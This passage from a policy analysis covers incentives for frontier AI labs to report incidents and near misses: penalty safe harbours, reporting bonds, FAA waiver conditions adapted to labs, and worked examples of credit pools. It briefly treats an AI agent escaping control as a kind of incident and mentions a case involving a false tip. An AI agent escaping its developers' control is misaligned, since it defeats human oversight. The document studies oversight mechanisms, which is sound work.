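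The brief recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing or use inside a lab. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. Labs would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, and plan fixes that would be checked. The brief also proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

A legal duty to report can produce vague reports on its own, so it makes sense to combine it with protection from penalties. But the two also conflict, because protection rewards labs for reporting near misses that the law already requires them to report. Its value depends on whether it gets labs to tell regulators more than the minimum.

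IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability safe harbours earlier, and also suggested something like a bond, which developers would pay when they joined a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. In the four-flaw example, lab A loses 2 units by reporting flaw 1, because reporting costs it 8 and earns it 6. If the pool had a 25% chance of discovering that A had withheld the flaw, a bond of more than 8 units would make reporting the better choice for A. The bond needs no outside payer, but it works only if the pool can sometimes discover what a lab has hidden.

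The FAA's four conditions would need changes before a regulator could apply them to labs.

| Condition for pilots | Difficulty for AI labs |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Nobody orders an agent to escape, so almost every incident would qualify unless the test is whether the lab took reasonable precautions |
| No crime, accident or lack of competence | The exclusion of accidents carries over well, since it limits relief to cases where nobody was hurt |
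| No violation found in the previous five years | A lab that runs agents constantly could lose its protection within weeks |
| A report within ten days | The clock could start when the lab should have noticed, but somebody has to decide when that was |

Under the third condition, a pilot who has used the waiver may not qualify again for five years, because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. For labs, a regulator could instead protect the first report of each kind of failure and withdraw protection if the same failure recurs because the lab didn't fix it.

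The fourth condition could be hard to apply to a case like Philadelphia. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October, so it might have met a ten-day deadline counted from detection. If the deadline were counted from when better monitoring would have caught the tip, Anthropic probably missed it by weeks.

### How relief changes lab A's choice

In the four-flaw example, lab A earned 3 units of credit for reporting flaw 2 alone and 9 for reporting flaws 1 and 2 together. Reporting flaw 2 cost it 1 unit. A penalty waiver changes only the cost of reporting flaw 1, not these credits.

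| Cost of reporting flaw 1 | A's net gain from reporting both | A's net gain from flaw 2 only | A reports | Worth of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | Flaw 2 | 18 |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Flaw 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Both | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Both | 24 |

Relief has to remove more than 2 of A's 8 units of cost before A will report. If fines and the cost of an investigation account for 3, a full waiver reduces A's cost to 5 and A reports. If they account for only 1.5 and the rest is lost business, A stays silent even with complete immunity. Anyone designing a safe harbour should therefore try to find out how much of a lab's cost comes from penalties the government can waive.

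The fund could get the same report by raising its price for every flaw from 6 to just over 8 units. It would then pay more than 32 units for the four flaws instead of 24, and three quarters of the increase would go to flaws the labs would have reported anyway. Paying more for flaw 1 alone would be cheaper, but the pool would have to know what the report costs A.

A waiver also has drawbacks, which depend on what the government waives. Cancelling an investigation saves staff time on both sides but may leave a dangerous practice in place. Cancelling a fine costs the treasury money and weakens the deterrent. If the waiver blocks a lawsuit by someone the agent injured, the victim bears the loss instead of the lab, which is why the exclusion of accidents matters.

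Protection from penalties avoids several problems with Shapley credit because the pool doesn't need a value function. A lab can't gain by filing copies or using false names, since a penalty can be waived only once. A second report of the same flaw also doesn't reduce the protection for the first.

That last property can be useful. Suppose six labs independently discover a flaw worth 6 units, and each lab loses 1.5 units by reporting it. If all six reported, each would get 1 unit, so at most four will report. If relief reduces the loss to 0.5, all six report and the labs in the pool learn how widespread the flaw is.

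The drawback is that a lab gets the same protection for its hundredth trivial near miss as for a discovery that could prevent a disaster. Unless somebody checks the quality of reports, it also gets the same protection for three vague sentences as for a month's investigation. This is manageable in aviation partly because analysts can phone the pilot, but analysts of an AI incident might have to read millions of lines of logs.

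### Using both

Relief and credit together can be too large. Suppose that without either, a lab expects to lose 8 units by reporting an incident and 3 by staying silent. Relief and credit worth more than 5 in total make reporting the better choice. If they total more than 8, the lab is better off than if the incident had never happened, apart from the cost of repairs. With a waiver worth 3 and a credit of 4, the total is 7 and the lab loses 1 unit by reporting. That is less than it would lose by staying silent, but it still gives the lab a reason to prevent the next incident.

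The range is narrower when an incident is unlikely to be discovered. If the lab loses nothing by staying silent, the pool has to offer more than 8 units to get the report, and the incident becomes profitable unless the lab has to pay for repairs. If repairs cost 2 units, the pool can offer between 8 and 10. For a near miss that only three engineers know about and needed no repairs, no combination can reward the report without also rewarding the near miss. Audits and protected whistleblowers could help by making silence riskier.

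Within these limits, a sensible arrangement would use protection from penalties to encourage the first report and credit to reward later analysis. A lab would qualify for protection by sending a short account within ten days of discovering an incident, and could then earn credit for analysing it. The pool would only have to estimate the value of the analysis, which it has more time to examine, and not the value of the admission.

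Protection would have to come from governments, since a private exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's can't waive a fine. Credit could come from the pool, but awarding it normally requires a record of who filed each report. To keep fewer records, a pool could adapt NASA's returned strip by giving each lab a numbered receipt and deleting the lab's name. The lab could present the receipt later to claim credit or to prove to a regulator that it had reported on time. A lab that valued secrecy more than credit could choose not to present it.
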